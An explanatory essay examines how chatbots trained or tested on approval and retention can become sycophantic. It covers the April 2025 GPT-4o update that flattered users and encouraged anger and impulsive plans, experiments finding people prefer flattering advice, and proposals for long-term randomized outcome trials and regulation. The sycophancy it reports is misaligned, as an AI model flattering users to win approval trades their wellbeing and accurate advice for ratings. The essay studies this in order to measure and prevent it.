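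Thumbs-up ratings, comparisons between answers and return visits are all proxies for whether an answer helped. A thumbs-up shows how an answer seemed before the user had acted on it, and only some users press the button. Someone comparing two answers about a rash usually can't tell which would lead to the right treatment. A user may come back because the last advice worked or because the problem hasn't gone away. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats regular visits as a sign of usefulness, but adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

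Slingshot AI uses the same kind of measure for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report that eight rounds of tests, each lasting about 48 hours, raised the share of users who returned the next day by an estimated 13 percent. They chose this measure over depression scores because the app records it automatically, while many users don't complete surveys. They also cite evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more.

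That evidence doesn't justify the choice. People may keep using the app because they are already improving. Even if using it does help, a change that brings people back by flattering them might not. The company rejects versions that do worse on its tests for safety and sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a later method for Ash that combines retention with signals of users' welfare. Both precautions are sensible, but the company would still need to find out whether users recover.

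### The update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

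Users who tried OpenAI's update in A/B tests liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that they were also more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable user results.

The A/B test had a control group, so it could measure the update's effect on users' approval, but not its effect on people's lives.

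Users complained almost immediately, so public feedback caught flattery this crude. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are a serious warning, but they can't show how many crises the chatbot caused, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis without it.

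OpenAI promised to block future releases if a model behaved badly, even when A/B tests looked good. It later released a less validating model, which some users found cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5 percent by the end of the year. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported another backlash from users who missed its personality.

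### People prefer flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read advice that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

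The table shows how much flattering advice changed people's ratings, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) |
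| Real conflict, live chat | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

People also trusted the flattering advice more and were more willing to ask the same source again. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore pick the one that made people less willing to apologise.

This is strong evidence that people can approve more of the worse adviser, at least in the imagined disputes. It is weaker evidence that flattery leaves people worse off than no advice, because the other chatbot expressed disapproval of them and may have made them more apologetic than they would have been on their own. In the real conflicts, some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up.

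A longer trial deals with some of these problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The flattering chatbot's users found their conversations more helpful than the neutral chatbot's users did, but were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small and was an exploratory result, so it needs confirmation. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

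Sharma and colleagues looked for the same conflict in ordinary use of Claude. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

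The study can't show that the worrying behaviour earned the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. It does suggest that ratings are more informative when users recognise the harm. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice or judgement and showed signs of harm, often by saying they regretted it. It stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

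Training a model on approval doesn't always make it worse. Sharma and colleagues had a preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it.

### Ratings given in hindsight

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. An AI model stood in for the customers during training. The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 real people, who made their choice before learning whether the product met their requirements.

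| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one assistant had misled many of its customers. This demonstrates the problem clearly, but shopping is an easy case for the remedy because a customer who needs an 8K television can check whether the set is 8K. Someone who left a partner on a chatbot's advice can't find out what staying would have been like, and any simulation of it would be guesswork. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's judgements again as their experience grows. That would catch advice that plainly failed, but it could miss harm that people don't recognise, since most of the Cambridge-Somerville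 men who replied still praised the program after thirty years.

### Are AI developers like the people who ran social programs?

In some ways, AI developers are in the same position as Cabot's counsellors. Users are often grateful, and a developer who takes their gratitude as evidence that the chatbot helped can make the same mistake the counsellors did. The developer sees the conversation but not the harms that may follow, such as an apology the user never makes or a friend who stops calling. These may come months later, when nothing connects them to the chatbot.

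Developers can also make the mistake worse. A youth worker who takes gratitude as proof that a program works keeps running the same program, but a company that trains on approval changes its product to get more approval. If users give flattery higher ratings, repeated training can make the product more flattering without anyone intending it.

But developers have advantages over youth workers. They can assign users to different versions of a product at almost no cost and include enough of them to detect very rare harms. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 0.08 percent, it would need about 1.2 million users in each group. Two such groups would make up only 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Signs in conversations are still a proxy for illness, since a rise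 could mean that users are more ill or just more open. Developers who find a problem can also change the product in days, whereas Tennessee's researchers needed years to discover the effects of pre-kindergarten.

Speed also has drawbacks. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so any version would have been replaced before a one-year follow-up ended. A mistake also reaches all users at once, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A bad mentor might harm a few boys, but a change that harmed one in a thousand ChatGPT users would harm 500,000 people.

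### How developers could measure outcomes

A developer could keep a random 1 percent of users on an earlier version for six months and compare them with an equal number who got the new one. If versions change too fast for this, the developer could instead keep a particular feature, such as memory or a warmer tone, switched off for one group through several updates. The results would still be useful after the original model was retired. Urgent safety fixes would have to go to both groups.

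The developer would then survey everyone in both groups, including people who had stopped using the product. It would be better to ask about events, such as whether they had seen a doctor or made up with a relative, than to ask whether the chatbot had helped. Getting answers is hard, though. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Flattered users may also be more willing to reply, so the developer would need to pay people to answer and follow up with those who don't.

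Companies could still use quick measures for most decisions if they checked them against slow ones. At Meta, Li and colleagues used a model that predicted whether users would return within six hours to forecast the results of seven-day engagement tests. In one set of 113 comparisons, the model's raw scores gave 72 definite forecasts, 31 of them in the wrong direction. After the researchers calibrated the scores on earlier experiments and added other information, none of the forecasts was in the wrong direction. Since six-hour visits were such a poor guide to a week's engagement without calibration, developers can't assume that a week's engagement predicts a user's mental health a year later. They could use the same method to test whether it does.

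Outside evaluators should have access to the assignments and outcomes, and the right to publish what they find, because a company has a strong motive to overlook harm from a popular feature. The company should also publicly register the main outcomes it will measure before the test, along with the amount of harm that would make it withdraw the change, so that it can't pick the most favourable results afterwards. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits of sycophancy before release. Such audits would be quicker than outcome studies and would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, but they only catch harms that someone already knows how to test for.

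### Delay and regulation

The main objection is that waiting for trials would delay benefits. If a new model recognises users in crisis better than the old one, holding it back for six months would leave people with worse help. Withholding it from only 1 percent of users avoids most of this delay but exposes the other 99 percent to any harm while the study runs. That is a reasonable compromise for a small update to a general chatbot. A chatbot sold to people with depression should have a trial first, because its users are more vulnerable and researchers can get initial results within weeks, as the Therabot trial showed.

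American states began regulating mental-health chatbots in 2025, but mostly without asking for such evidence. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed professionals may use it for tasks such as administration. Utah requires companies to tell users that a mental-health chatbot is not human and restricts the sale of their data. It also offers a legal defence to companies whose written policy includes testing before release, regular reviews of safety and efficacy, and putting users' mental health before engagement. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

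None of these three laws requires a company to show that its chatbot leaves users better off than similar people who don't use it. The US Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence of benefit for software sold as a treatment, but by November 2025 it had not authorised any mental-health device based on generative AI. A company can often avoid that review by selling its chatbot for general wellness instead.
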